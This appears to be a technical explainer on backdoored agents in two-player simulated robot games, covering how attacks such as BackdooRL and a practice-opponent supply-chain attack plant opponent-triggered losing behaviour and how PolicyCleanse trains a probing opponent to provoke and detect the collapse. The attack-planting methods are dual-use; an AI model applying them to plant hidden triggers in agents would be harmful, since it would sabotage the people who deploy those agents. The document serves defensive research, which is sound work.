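# Detecting backdoored agents in competitive games by provoking a collapse in their reward

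## Two-player games, trained agents and hidden triggers

A backdoor in a game-playing agent is a tendency to lose that someone plants during training and that stays hidden until the opponent behaves in a particular way. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, trained a backdoored agent for You Shall Not Pass, a simulated game in which one humanoid robot runs for a finish line and another tries to block it. The agent won 49.9% of its matches against normal opponents, about as many as an untampered agent (49.5%), but only 17.0% when the opponent opened the match by standing oddly still. In a variant where the signal was a bent left arm, the agent won none of 1,000 matches after the signal. In a match that Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) use as an illustration in *PolicyCleanse*, the humanoid falls over as soon as the opponent makes its signal movements.

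Researchers call such an agent a backdoored agent or Trojan agent, and they call the opponent's signal movements the trigger. A benign agent is trained without a backdoor. A suspect agent is a trained agent whose recipient does not know which kind it is. One way to examine a suspect agent is to play against it, look for opponent behaviour that makes its results collapse, and then work out whether a backdoor or something more ordinary caused the collapse.

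### States, actions and rewards

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step the game is in some state $s$, which for two robots means the positions, speeds and contacts of both bodies. The agent receives an observation, usually only part of the state, and chooses an action $a$, a list of numbers that drive its joints. Its policy $\pi$, which is a neural network for all the agents discussed below, turns observations into actions or into probabilities over actions.

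After each step the game pays the agent a reward $r_t$, which may be negative. The sum over a stretch of play is the agent's accumulated reward. During training later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, and the agent tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced the games that most of this research uses and set $\gamma = 0.995$. With this discount factor, a 1,000-point win 100 steps ahead counts for about 606 points now.

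### Fixing one player

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. The usual model is a two-player Markov game, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, $A_1$ and $A_2$, a reward function for each player, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the two actions, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state.

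Player 1 cannot say which move is best without knowing how player 2 will answer, and while both are learning the answer keeps shifting. Now let player 2 keep to one policy $\pi_2$. Player 1 then faces

$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2),$$

with an integral in place of the sum where actions are continuous. The same averaging applies to player 1's reward. Take an invented example. In a certain state the fixed opponent ducks with probability 0.7 and charges with probability 0.3. If player 1 steps left, it falls with probability 0.1 against a duck and 0.6 against a charge. Its chance of falling is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and player 1 can treat that 0.25 as a fact about the world, much like the friction of the floor. The two-player game has become a one-player problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

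To test for a backdoor by provoking it, the auditor freezes the suspect agent, takes the opponent's side, and treats "make this agent do badly" as a one-player problem. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used the same reduction in *Adversarial Policies* to train opponents that beat fixed agents. They argue that freezing is realistic because engineers in safety-critical work normally validate a model and then stop training it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. They also point out that if the frozen agent is a black box, the transition function $T_1$ is unknown even to someone who knows the game's physics, because it depends on the agent's policy $\pi_2$. The auditor therefore cannot calculate the worst opponent and has to find it by playing.

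### How the agents learn and remember

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's parameters directly. The agent plays a batch of games, and for each action the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$: how much better things went than it would expect from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A big change on the strength of one batch can ruin a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, holds the change down. With $l_t$ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

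$$\min\big(l_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(l_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a good action had probability 0.10, PPO gives no further credit for raising that probability above 0.12. Attackers use PPO to train an agent that loses quickly, and defenders use it to train an opponent that provokes the loss.

Behavioural cloning trains a network to imitate an expert without using a reward. The training data are recordings of the expert's play, stored as pairs of states $s$ and actions $a$. Training minimises $\sum \ell(\pi(s), a)$, the total distance between the network's actions $\pi(s)$ and the expert's actions $a$ over the recorded states. If some recordings show an "expert" that collapses after a certain movement by its opponent, the network can learn to do the same.

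A feed-forward network has no memory, so its action depends only on the current observation. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent design that retains information for longer than simpler ones, though Wang and colleagues say its memory fades and lasts only hundreds of steps. Their attack depends on this memory because the opponent shows the trigger movement briefly and the agent has to keep losing after it ends.

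Memory complicates the one-player reduction. The formula for $T_1$ assumes that the fixed player's action depends only on the state $s$, but an LSTM's action also depends on what it has stored. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by including "trigger active" or "trigger inactive" in the state. The formula then holds, but an auditor outside the network cannot observe that part of the state, so the one-player problem is partly hidden from the auditor. This conclusion is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

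### The simulated games

Bansal and colleagues released their games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player is either an "ant", a four-legged robot with 8 driven joints, or a two-legged humanoid with 17. An action is one number per driven joint. The table lists the settings that recur in backdoor research, with sizes from Guo and colleagues.

| Game | Body | Who wins | Numbers in an observation | Numbers in an action |
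|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Ant | The first to reach the goal on the far side | 122 | 8 |
| Run to Goal | Humanoid | The first to reach the goal on the far side | 380 | 17 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid | The runner if it reaches the line, otherwise the blocker | 380 | 17 |
| Sumo | Humanoid | The one that knocks the other down or out of the ring | 395 | 17 |

Each agent observes its own joint angles, joint velocities and contact forces, as well as its opponent's relative position and joint angles. Humanoids also observe some other measurements of their own bodies. Sumo adds the torso's orientation, the distance to the edge of the ring and the time left. A trigger reaches the agent through the opponent's joint angles. Guo and colleagues tried dozens of times to plant a backdoor in Sumo with ants, but the agents mostly stood still and the games ended in ties.

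The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. If Run to Goal or Sumo ends in a draw, both players get −1,000. A Sumo match also counts as a draw if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. A blocker that stops the runner but ends the game on the ground gets 0.

When games can end in a tie, counting only losses can make a harmful trigger look helpful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Run to Goal with humanoids, the trigger cut the agent's wins from 47.1% to 9.9%, but its losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the games ended in a tie. The original scoring penalizes a tie as much as a loss, so the agent's reward correctly shows that the trigger hurt its performance.

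A score given only at the end of a game can't show how an agent is doing midway through. Bansal and colleagues also defined rewards for every step, which they used in roughly the first 10 to 15% of training to teach basic movement and then phased out. In Run to Goal, a humanoid earns points for forward speed and loses points for effort, hard impacts and distance from the goal. It also gets +5 for each step its body is at standing height and −5 for each step it is not. This height reward alone puts a fallen humanoid 500 points behind a standing one after 50 steps. For an ant, the same reward is only +1 or −1, a gap of 100 points over 50 steps, so trouble in an ant shows up less clearly in its reward.

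Much of the evidence comes from these few settings. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) still uses all four for backdoors that an opponent triggers, and Chen and colleagues use the two versions of Run to Goal along with a simulated wireless network and Atari games. The benign and backdoored agents in these experiments can also differ in more than the backdoor. Guo and colleagues used a feed-forward network for their benign agents in Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, but an LSTM for every backdoored agent. The LSTM's memory might explain some of the contrast between the two groups, although this is an inference from their experimental setup and nobody has reported measuring it.

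### What the auditor has to work with

Training a strong agent takes a lot of play and tuning. Chen and colleagues write that practitioners increasingly avoid this work by getting trained agents from vendors or public repositories. The supplier could then be the attacker, since it controlled the whole training process, including the data and rewards, and the customer sees only the finished agent.

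Guo and colleagues assume an auditor who can run the suspect agent in its game and record observations, state changes and the agent's rewards. The auditor knows nothing about how the agent was trained and lacks its value network, a companion network that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state and would be an obvious place to look for trouble. The auditor therefore needs a simulator. A video game already provides one, but somebody has to build one for a robot or a telephone network. Chen and colleagues argue that this is less of an obstacle than it was, since engineers in those fields already test their systems on simulated copies.

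The auditor wants to know whether the agent has a backdoor and, if it has, to make the agent safe to use. To detect a backdoor, the auditor only has to run the agent. Unlearning, which means training the agent further until it plays well even when the trigger appears, changes the agent's parameters, so the auditor needs access to them and enough resources for the training. Guo and colleagues state that their search does not require the agent's parameters, while Chen and colleagues list the same method among those that do, because they count unlearning as part of it. Chen and colleagues' own method leaves the parameters unchanged and picks substitute actions by simulation during play. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, likewise assume a defender who has the final policy but not the resources to retrain it.

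A user's access to an agent also affects which backdoors they need to worry about. Wang and colleagues assume the user can read the program around the network and would notice an explicit instruction to start losing when the trigger appears, so the attacker has to hide the behaviour in the network's parameters. A customer who can only send observations and receive actions would not see such an instruction, so Guo and Huang test agents that contain one.

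### Why methods for image classifiers do not carry over

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known detection method. The paper gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol appears in the picture. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it, the method takes each label in turn and computes the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier give that label to pictures from all the other classes. For most labels, the change has to be large. A backdoor works as a shortcut, so the attacker's chosen label needs a much smaller change, and an outlier test on the sizes identifies that label.

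That procedure depends on a classifier having a finite list of labels to go through and answering a picture immediately. An agent in a competitive game has no such list, and the failure of interest unfolds over many steps. Guo and colleagues found it hard to recognise the losing behaviour at its first step and much safer to judge it by the reward accumulated over 40 steps or more.

The auditor cannot write a trigger directly into the agent's input. Someone testing an image classifier can change any pixel, but in a game the opponent can affect what the agent observes only by moving its own body, and the game's physics determines the result. Gleave and colleagues compare this to driving, where another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. The auditor can therefore use only triggers that some sequence of moves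 can produce.

The trigger is also far larger than the patch of 3 by 3 pixels that Guo and Huang use in their image-based games. It is a sequence of moves whose length the auditor does not know, and each move is a set of continuous values. At 25 steps, the default length in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, a humanoid's trigger consists of 25 × 17 = 425 numbers. Even if each joint could only push fully one way or the other, there would be $2^{425}$, or about $10^{128}$, sequences of that length, and the auditor would have to consider other lengths as well.

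An auditor cannot try every possible sequence, but does not need to find the attacker's exact one. A network that has learned to respond to a trigger may not have learned its precise form, and Guo and colleagues found that other sequences could cause the same failure. Any such sequence that the auditor finds is called a pseudo-trigger. The auditor can use the agent's falling reward to guide the search for one, then apply the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to reward totals instead of patch sizes.

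## How a backdoor set off by an opponent is planted, and how it shows in play

Most early backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning agents needed direct control over what the agent observed, such as the pixels of an Atari screen. Wang and colleagues made the opponent's behaviour the trigger, so anyone who plays against the agent can set off the backdoor. Their attack, BackdooRL, has shaped later defences. Guo and colleagues designed their test around it and described it as the only effective backdoor attack then known for competitive games. In 2026, Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues each rebuilt it to test newer defences.

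### Two policies in one network

The attacker starts with two policies. The winning policy $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is an ordinary competent player, and the fast-failing policy $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is a player trained to lose. The backdoored agent should combine them as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{T}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger has appeared,} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

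A programmer could write this rule as a plain "if" statement, with a variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Wang and colleagues write such a program, but only to produce training data, because a customer who read the code would notice the branch. The program plays many games against an opponent that sometimes performs the trigger and otherwise plays to win. The recordings show a player that plays competently but collapses if its opponent makes the trigger movement.

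An LSTM then learns to imitate all of these recordings by behavioural cloning. The program that produced them received a direct signal when the trigger appeared, but the recordings omit that signal, so the network can reproduce the collapse only by learning to recognise the trigger from the opponent's observed movements. No label marks where the trigger begins and ends or which details of the movement matter. That may be one reason other movements can set off the same failure, though this is an inference from the training method.

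The poisoning rate is the share of recorded games that contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues used 500 poisoned games alongside 2,000 normal ones, and Guo and colleagues poisoned at least 20% of their recordings.

### Why the agent has to fail quickly

The attacker wants a short trigger because an opponent that behaves strangely for long attracts attention. For the attack to work, the agent has to lose before its memory of the trigger fades. Otherwise it may go back to playing well and still win.

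The simplest way to lose is to do nothing, but this can be slow. In Run to Goal with ants, a motionless ant blocks the opponent's path, and the opponent needs many steps to get around it. A faster loser would step aside first. To avoid designing such behaviour by hand for every game, Wang and colleagues train the failing policy by reinforcement learning. They freeze the opponent, reverse the sign of the agent's reward $R_1$ and add a constant penalty $c < 0$ for every step, so that the agent maximises

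$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \big(c - R_1(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big).$$

Reversing the sign turns the 1,000 points lost in a defeat into 1,000 points gained, and the per-step penalty $c$ makes an early defeat worth more than a late one. As an invented example, suppose $c = -2$ and ignore discounting and every reward except the final one. Losing at step 54 scores 1,000 − 108 = 892, while losing at step 110 scores 1,000 − 220 = 780. The attacker uses the same one-player reduction as the auditor, with the roles exchanged.

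Wang and colleagues compared the resulting policy with an agent that takes no action, playing each against a normal opponent. The difference was largest in Run to Goal with humanoids, where the fast-failing agent lost after 53.56 steps on average and the idle one after 109.87. The averages were 40.23 and 60.87 steps in Sumo, and 223.48 and 265.79 in Run to Goal with ants. The difference was smallest in You Shall Not Pass, at 62.96 and 71.68 steps, perhaps because an idle player already loses quickly in that game.

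The agent's need to fail quickly helps the defender. If an agent throws itself to the ground within a few dozen steps, the drop in its reward is much easier to see than if it plays slightly worse for the rest of the match. An attacker can slow the failure down to hide it, but then the agent has to remember the trigger for longer.

### What the trigger does in each game

Wang and colleagues tested the finished agents with and without the trigger and compared them with untampered agents. For the main results, the trigger was an opponent standing still. It came at the start of the game except in Sumo, where they delayed it by around 60 steps because the game is a tie if a player falls before any contact.

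| Game | Untampered agent: wins | Backdoored agent, no trigger: wins / ties / losses | Backdoored agent, trigger shown: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0% | 49.9% / 5.1% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 2.4% / 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% / 0.7% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 69.3% / 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.5% | 49.9% / 0.0% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 0.0% / 83.0% |
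| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% / 42.2% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 54.7% / 34.4% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this in their abstract as a 17% to 37% drop in the win rate, measured in percentage points. With the trigger, the agent failed to win about half of the games it would otherwise have won in Run to Goal with ants, and nearly four fifths in Run to Goal with humanoids.

The paper also reports that the agent's losses rose by 4% to 33%, but this range excludes Run to Goal with humanoids, where the agent tied more often. Its average final reward still fell from −58 to −802 points, because Bansal and colleagues score a tie in this game like a defeat.

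Without the trigger, the backdoored agents won about as often as untampered ones in three of the four games. In Sumo, they won 28.1% of the time, against 35.5% for untampered agents. If each figure comes from 1,000 games, chance would usually account for a gap of only two or three points, so the backdoor probably did some harm to normal play. Guo and colleagues also found their Sumo agents unusually sensitive, in that almost any movement unlike a normal opponent's could make them fail, including those of a probing policy that had barely begun to train. They suggest that these agents had overfitted to normal opponents. Such a backdoor is easy to set off, but the movement that sets it off may have little to do with the attacker's trigger.

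Later experiments reproduced the effect with varying strength. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the attack, the trigger cut the backdoored agent's win rate from 48.7% to 18.3% in You Shall Not Pass, from 49.9% to 18.8% in Run to Goal with ants, and from 33.0% to 15.9% in Sumo. Chen and colleagues got a much weaker backdoor in Run to Goal with humanoids, where the triggered agent still won 34.7% of its games, compared with 47.0% for a benign agent facing the same triggers. An auditor therefore can't count on the near-total collapse seen in the original experiment.

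### The trigger's form, its length and the poisoning rate

Wang and colleagues chose standing still because the trigger has to differ from normal play without looking odd. They write that people could not spot it by eye in any of their experiments, though they report no test with viewers. Other movements did more damage. In Run to Goal with humanoids, an opponent that shifted to the left cut the agent's win rate to 2.9%, and one that bent its left arm cut it to 4.0%. In Sumo, the agent's win rates against the same two movements were 6.0% and 3.7%.

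Longer triggers generally did more damage. The next table gives the share of games that the backdoored agent still won, out of 1,000 played in each setting.

| Trigger length in steps | Run to Goal, ants | Run to Goal, humanoids | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
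| 100 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

Ants needed the longest triggers and also take the longest to lose, at over 200 steps. Fading memory of the trigger would explain both why ants need a long one and why a short one has a relatively mild effect. With only four games, this is only a plausible explanation, and ants differ from humanoids in other ways, such as having four legs, which makes them harder to knock over.

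An opponent that stands still for 100 steps is idle for a large part of the match. In a random sample of 500 games, most of the backdoored agent's matches lasted only 60 to 70 steps, so the longest trigger probably outlasted the match in some games. A normal racer should benefit from an idle opponent, so when an agent wins 5% of its races against one, or none at all, the opponent's skill cannot be the reason. An idle opponent is therefore an easy first test, although it will catch only backdoors that respond to idleness.

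A higher poisoning rate also makes the backdoor more damaging. In Run to Goal with ants, the triggered agent won 44.2% of its games when 10% of the recordings contained the trigger, 40.7% at 20%, 32.6% at 30% and 26.0% at 40%. The agent wins 49.9% without a trigger, so at the lowest rate the backdoor lowers its win rate by less than six percentage points. An attacker who poisons few recordings gets a backdoor that is harder to notice but of little use. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller drop than the original paper reported, perhaps partly because they poisoned only 20% of their recordings. Their wider mix of triggers may also have contributed.

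Once the backdoor is in the network, more practice against normal opponents weakens it but does not reliably remove it.

### A backdoor taught by a practice opponent

BackdooRL assumes that the attacker trains the agent. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. The victim trains its own agent, choosing the algorithm and network, but the agent practises against an opponent that somebody else supplied. The paper gives the example of a company that trains a self-driving car in simulated traffic and downloads the agents that drive the other cars.

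The supplied opponent observes only what any player in its position would observe, and it makes only legal moves. It cannot read or change the learner's observations, rewards or parameters, but it can choose how well to play. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger. If the learner then gives the response the attacker has chosen, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. This raises the learner's reward, so the unmodified training process reinforces the response, as it was designed to.

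Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on two-player versions of the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround. The trigger was four consecutive steps without an action, and the probability of starting one during training was 3%. They then measured how often a trigger at a random moment produced the planted response. For LSTM agents, this success rate ranged from 39.0% in one version of Pong to 91.3% in one version of Boxing. For convolutional networks, which saw only the last ten frames, it ranged from 31.4% to 67.3%. In the Boxing setting with the highest success rate, BackdooRL reached 93.6% with the same 3% share of poisoned material, so the attacker lost little there by giving up control of the training.

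The main result, a fall of more than 80% in the agent's average score, depends on the opponent using the trigger often. In that Boxing setting, the score fell from 82.6 to 67.9 when the opponent spent 10% of its steps on the trigger, and to 13.1 when it spent 30%. The attack also worked against an agent that had practised with varied opponents, and in Simple Push, a game with continuous actions. Liu and colleagues did not test it on the simulated robots that BackdooRL uses.

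They describe the attack as hard to notice during training because it leaves the usual summary figures looking the same. At a trigger probability of 1%, this holds for the agent's score. In Boxing, the average was 91.4 in clean training and 90.1 under attack. But in Surround, the average game grew from 1,241 steps to 1,837, well outside the reported margins of error. At 3%, the attack can also clearly harm normal play. A convolutional agent in Pong averaged 15.3 points against an opponent that never used the trigger, compared with 18.9 for an agent from clean training. A developer could notice these differences by comparing the results with a clean training run, but without one would have no reason to find a score of 15.3 suspicious.

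In the same Pong experiment, the backdoored agent's score fell from 15.3 to 9.4 as the opponent raised its share of trigger steps from zero to 30%. Against the same behaviour, the clean agent's score rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.4, as one would expect against a player that keeps pausing.

An agent from a trustworthy developer can still have a backdoor if any of its practice opponents came from outside. A team that trained its agent in-house against such opponents therefore has the same reason to test it as a customer who downloaded one. Unlike the customer, the team can also examine the opponents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacking agent needs some program code around its neural network to count its rewards and switch between several behaviours, so a practice opponent that changes its behaviour according to its own score deserves a closer look.

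The second consequence is that the failure can be brief. A BackdooRL agent should keep failing until the game ends, but in the supply-chain attack the agent makes a fixed sequence of bad moves, four steps long by default, and then returns to normal play. Each lapse may do it little harm, and the damage comes from repetition. A test that shows the agent one trigger and waits for a lasting collapse could therefore miss the backdoor, and an auditor would do better to repeat each candidate trigger many times within a game. Both points are inferences from the design of the attack. Liu and colleagues tested only further training as a defence and did not study detection.

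### How the collapse appears in the reward

A detector can measure the lasting failure of a BackdooRL agent. Guo and colleagues had the fast-failing policy and the benign policy each play against an opponent scripted to move at random, and added up each policy's rewards step by step. They repeated the comparison from different random starting conditions in You Shall Not Pass and both versions of Run to Goal. The failing policy's accumulated reward dropped noticeably below the benign one's. The failing agent's performance also declined when the opponent stood still.

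In an ordinary match, an agent's reward may fall because the other player is good, and a single match isn't enough to tell that apart from a backdoor. This is why the experiment needs a harmless opponent, one that moves randomly or stays still. If the reward keeps falling against such an opponent, the cause is the agent's own behaviour or the position it was in when the opponent stopped playing.

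The difference became clear only after about 40 steps. The agent takes time to fall, and once it has fallen, changes in speed or effort can easily hide the lost height reward in any single step. Chen and colleagues describe the same delay in their account of these backdoors, saying that the trigger activates the backdoor at once but the harm builds up over several steps as the agent drifts from its normal course.

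How much of the failure an auditor sees in those 40 steps depends on the agent's body. The fast-failing humanoids lost after 40 to 63 steps on average, so by step 40 the match is at or near its end. Ants took 223 steps, so at step 40 an ant is still far from defeat, and the auditor can detect the backdoor only from the trend in its reward.

This experiment used the failing policy on its own, whereas an auditor faces a network that has learned to imitate that policy and may forget the trigger during a game. Guo and colleagues also plotted the rewards of complete backdoored agents after the attacker's real trigger, and those rewards declined too. But when they built agents that responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random, instead of by failing fast, the agents lost less often, in at most 39.4% of games with ants and 75.9% with humanoids.

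BackdooRL's preferred trigger, an idle opponent, complicates detection when the auditor's test opponent also stands still, because it keeps repeating the trigger. A collapse is still suspicious, since a benign agent should do well against a player that never moves, but the auditor cannot tell whether an earlier movement or the idleness caused it. Replaying the game with an opponent that moves at random after the suspected trigger would help to separate the two causes. This check follows from the experiments above, but none of these papers reports having run it.

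## Training an opponent to provoke the suspect agent

PolicyCleanse, the method of Guo and colleagues, trains an opponent called the probing policy, which can act only for a short time at the start of a game and must then stop. It earns its main reward only if the suspect agent does badly while the probing policy is doing nothing. An auditor could instead freeze the suspect agent and train an ordinary opponent to beat it, but repeated defeats would be weak evidence of a backdoor because a good enough opponent also beats healthy agents.

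### One episode of the search

The auditor first picks an environment seed, which fixes the random starting conditions, and creates an untrained probing policy. Its network has two layers of 64 neurons and receives the same kind of observations as the suspect agent. For a humanoid, this comes to about 30,000 adjustable parameters. The auditor then repeats these steps:

1. Start the game and let the probing policy act against the suspect agent for $N$ steps (the performing phase).
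2. Make the opponent passive for another $M$ steps and record the suspect agent's reward at each step (the observing phase).
3. Add up the rewards from the observing phase and reverse the sign, so that a high total means the suspect agent did badly.
4. Give the probing policy +1,000 points if the total is abnormally high and −1,000 if it is not.
5. Update the probing policy with PPO and start again from the same seed.

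The suspect agent plays throughout but does not learn. If its network has a memory, as an LSTM does, the auditor should clear that memory before every episode, or a trigger from one episode could affect the next. This precaution follows from how an LSTM works and is not part of the published algorithm.

### The objective

Let $r_t$ be the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, counting from zero. The probing policy learns to maximise its average return

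$$G = -\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t} r_t + \gamma^{N} b .$$

The first term covers the performing phase. At each step the probing policy receives the negative of the suspect agent's reward, so it gains whenever the suspect agent loses points. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.995. The second term is the final payment $b$, which arrives at step $N$ and depends on the observing phase:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M-1} r_t, \qquad b = \begin{cases} +1000 & \text{if } R_{\text{sum}} \ge \tau, \\ -1000 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

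$R_{\text{sum}}$ is the reversed total from step 3, without discounting. The threshold $\tau$ separates ordinary totals from abnormal ones, and the auditor derives it from games in which the opponent stays idle. Guo and colleagues use this threshold for ants. For humanoids, they use a simpler condition and give the bonus if the suspect agent falls over. The values +1,000 and −1,000 match the games' own rewards for a win and a loss.

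The observing phase works only if the game gives a reward at every step. Bansal and colleagues phase out their step-by-step rewards during training, so an auditor who copied their final setting would usually be adding up 50 rewards of zero. The auditor therefore has to switch the step-by-step rewards back on for the test. This is an inference from the two papers' definitions.

### A worked episode

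In an invented episode with $N = 3$ and $M = 4$, the suspect agent earns +1 at each performing step. The opponent then goes passive, and the suspect agent earns −5, −8, −10 and −10.

| Step | Phase | Suspect agent's reward | Effect on the probing policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performing | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | Performing | +1 | −0.995 |
| 2 | Performing | +1 | −0.990 |
| 3 to 6 | Observing | −5, −8, −10, −10 | Decides the sign of the final payment |

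The four observing rewards add up to −33, so $R_{\text{sum}} = 33$. The performing phase lowers the probing policy's return by 2.985 points. The final reward comes at step 3, so its discounted size is $0.995^3 \times 1000 = 985.07$ points. If 33 passes the threshold, this reward is positive and the return is 985.07 − 2.985, or about +982. If it does not, the reward is negative and the return is about −988.

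The probing policy's return depends almost entirely on its final reward. Making the suspect agent earn −1 instead of +1 at every performing step would have improved the probing policy's return by about 6 points, whereas passing the threshold improves it by about 1,970. The final reward also dominates in the real settings, though by a smaller margin. With $N = 10$ performing steps, the difference in height reward between a standing and a fallen humanoid adds up to at most 98 discounted points, while the final reward makes a difference of about 1,902.

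The final reward also gives no credit for coming close. If the threshold were 30, an episode with a total of 29 would receive the same −1,000 as one in which the suspect agent played perfectly. Until the first success, every episode ends with this penalty, so it can't show which actions were better. Only the small rewards from the performing phase can guide the search, and they favour actions that hurt the suspect agent immediately. A backdoor does most of its damage later, so these rewards may guide the search only weakly or lead it away from the backdoor.

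Bansal and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained agents to play these games. An agent learns nothing from a reward for winning until it wins by chance, and an agent that cannot yet walk almost never wins. They found that agents could not learn without the step-by-step rewards. An auditor could similarly replace the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with $R_{\text{sum}}$. Guo and colleagues describe the reward that way in the caption to an overview diagram, but they use fixed rewards in both their equation and their algorithm. A graded reward would guide the search earlier, though it would also reward the probing policy for causing ordinary dips in performance. Guo and colleagues do not compare the two versions.

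### How PPO updates the probing policy

The probing policy needs some randomness to discover anything. In the usual setup for continuous actions, the network outputs an average action and the opponent takes a randomly varied version of it. Episodes from the same seed therefore differ, and PPO can compare their results.

To make the comparison, the auditor trains a value network, $V$, alongside the probing policy. This does not require access to the suspect agent's own value network. Write $q_t$ for the probing policy's reward at step $t$, which is $-r_t$ during the performing phase and $b$ at the end. The prediction error at each step is

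$$\delta_t = q_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $V$ set to zero once the episode is over. A positive $\delta_t$ means the step went better than $V$ predicted. The advantage of an action combines this error with the later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Guo and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.95$, so each step back multiplies an error by 0.995 × 0.95, or about 0.945. If the probing policy unexpectedly earns the bonus, the first action of a 10-step performing phase gets about 57% of the credit that the end of the phase gets, compared with about 11% for a 40-step phase. Early moves in a long trigger are therefore harder to learn at first. The problem eases once $V$ is higher for states that tend to lead to the bonus, because the credit then arrives sooner.

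At the first success, the return may be near +950 when $V$ has learned to expect about −950, so the advantage is huge. PPO usually makes several passes over the same batch of play before collecting a new one, and its clipping keeps this advantage from changing the policy too much during those passes. If all ten actions in a humanoid's performing phase reached the limit of 1.2 times their previous probability, the whole sequence would become about six times as probable ($1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$). A sequence that was very rare will still be rare, so it has to succeed several times before the policy performs it reliably.

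*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compares training with and without this limit on seven simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping or any other penalty on large changes averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on one task.

Even with clipping, the policy can settle on the wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that methods of this kind can get stuck in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the return although a very different behaviour would do better. For a probing policy, the local optimum might be a movement that slightly disturbs the suspect agent during the performing phase but never sets off the backdoor. As the policy becomes more consistent, it tries fewer alternatives. An auditor could delay this by using PPO's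 optional bonus for varied actions, and could also restart the search from another seed.

### Does the training help?

Because the probing policy has only weak guidance before its first success, it may do no better than random movement. Chen and colleagues compared the two on backdoored agents in Run to Goal, which the original paper had not done. They used 500 seeds and allowed up to 1,000 episodes for each.

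| Opponent | Seeds with a pseudo-trigger, humanoids | Seeds with a pseudo-trigger, ants |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.0% | 58.6% |
| Trained probing policy | 60.9% | 59.5% |

With humanoids, the probing policy was far more successful than random actions. Some of that advantage could come from its starting point, since an untrained network does not move like an opponent that draws every action uniformly at random. With ants, the two methods differed by only 0.9 percentage points, far less than the reported standard deviations of 17.5 points for the probing policy and 23.5 for random actions. An auditor testing an ant should try random actions first, because they need no training and work about as well.

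Chen and colleagues suggest that random movements work in ants because an ant's range of motion is more limited, so it is easier to hit on a trigger by chance. A second possible explanation is that a random humanoid may spend most of its performing phase falling over, and show the suspect agent little else. Bansal and colleagues noticed that a humanoid with a random policy cannot stand and loses within a few steps, whereas an ant with a random policy is still a decent opponent in a small arena. The second explanation is an inference from this observation, and nobody has tested it against the first.

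### How long the probing policy should act

Guo and colleagues set $N$ to 40 steps for ants and 10 for the three humanoid games. They based these values on how rewards fell in their earlier experiments, on the BackdooRL results, and on a set of backdoored agents reserved for tuning. An auditor with a new game has no such set and would probably have to plant a few backdoors to find a suitable $N$. A value tuned on one kind of backdoor may work less well on other kinds.

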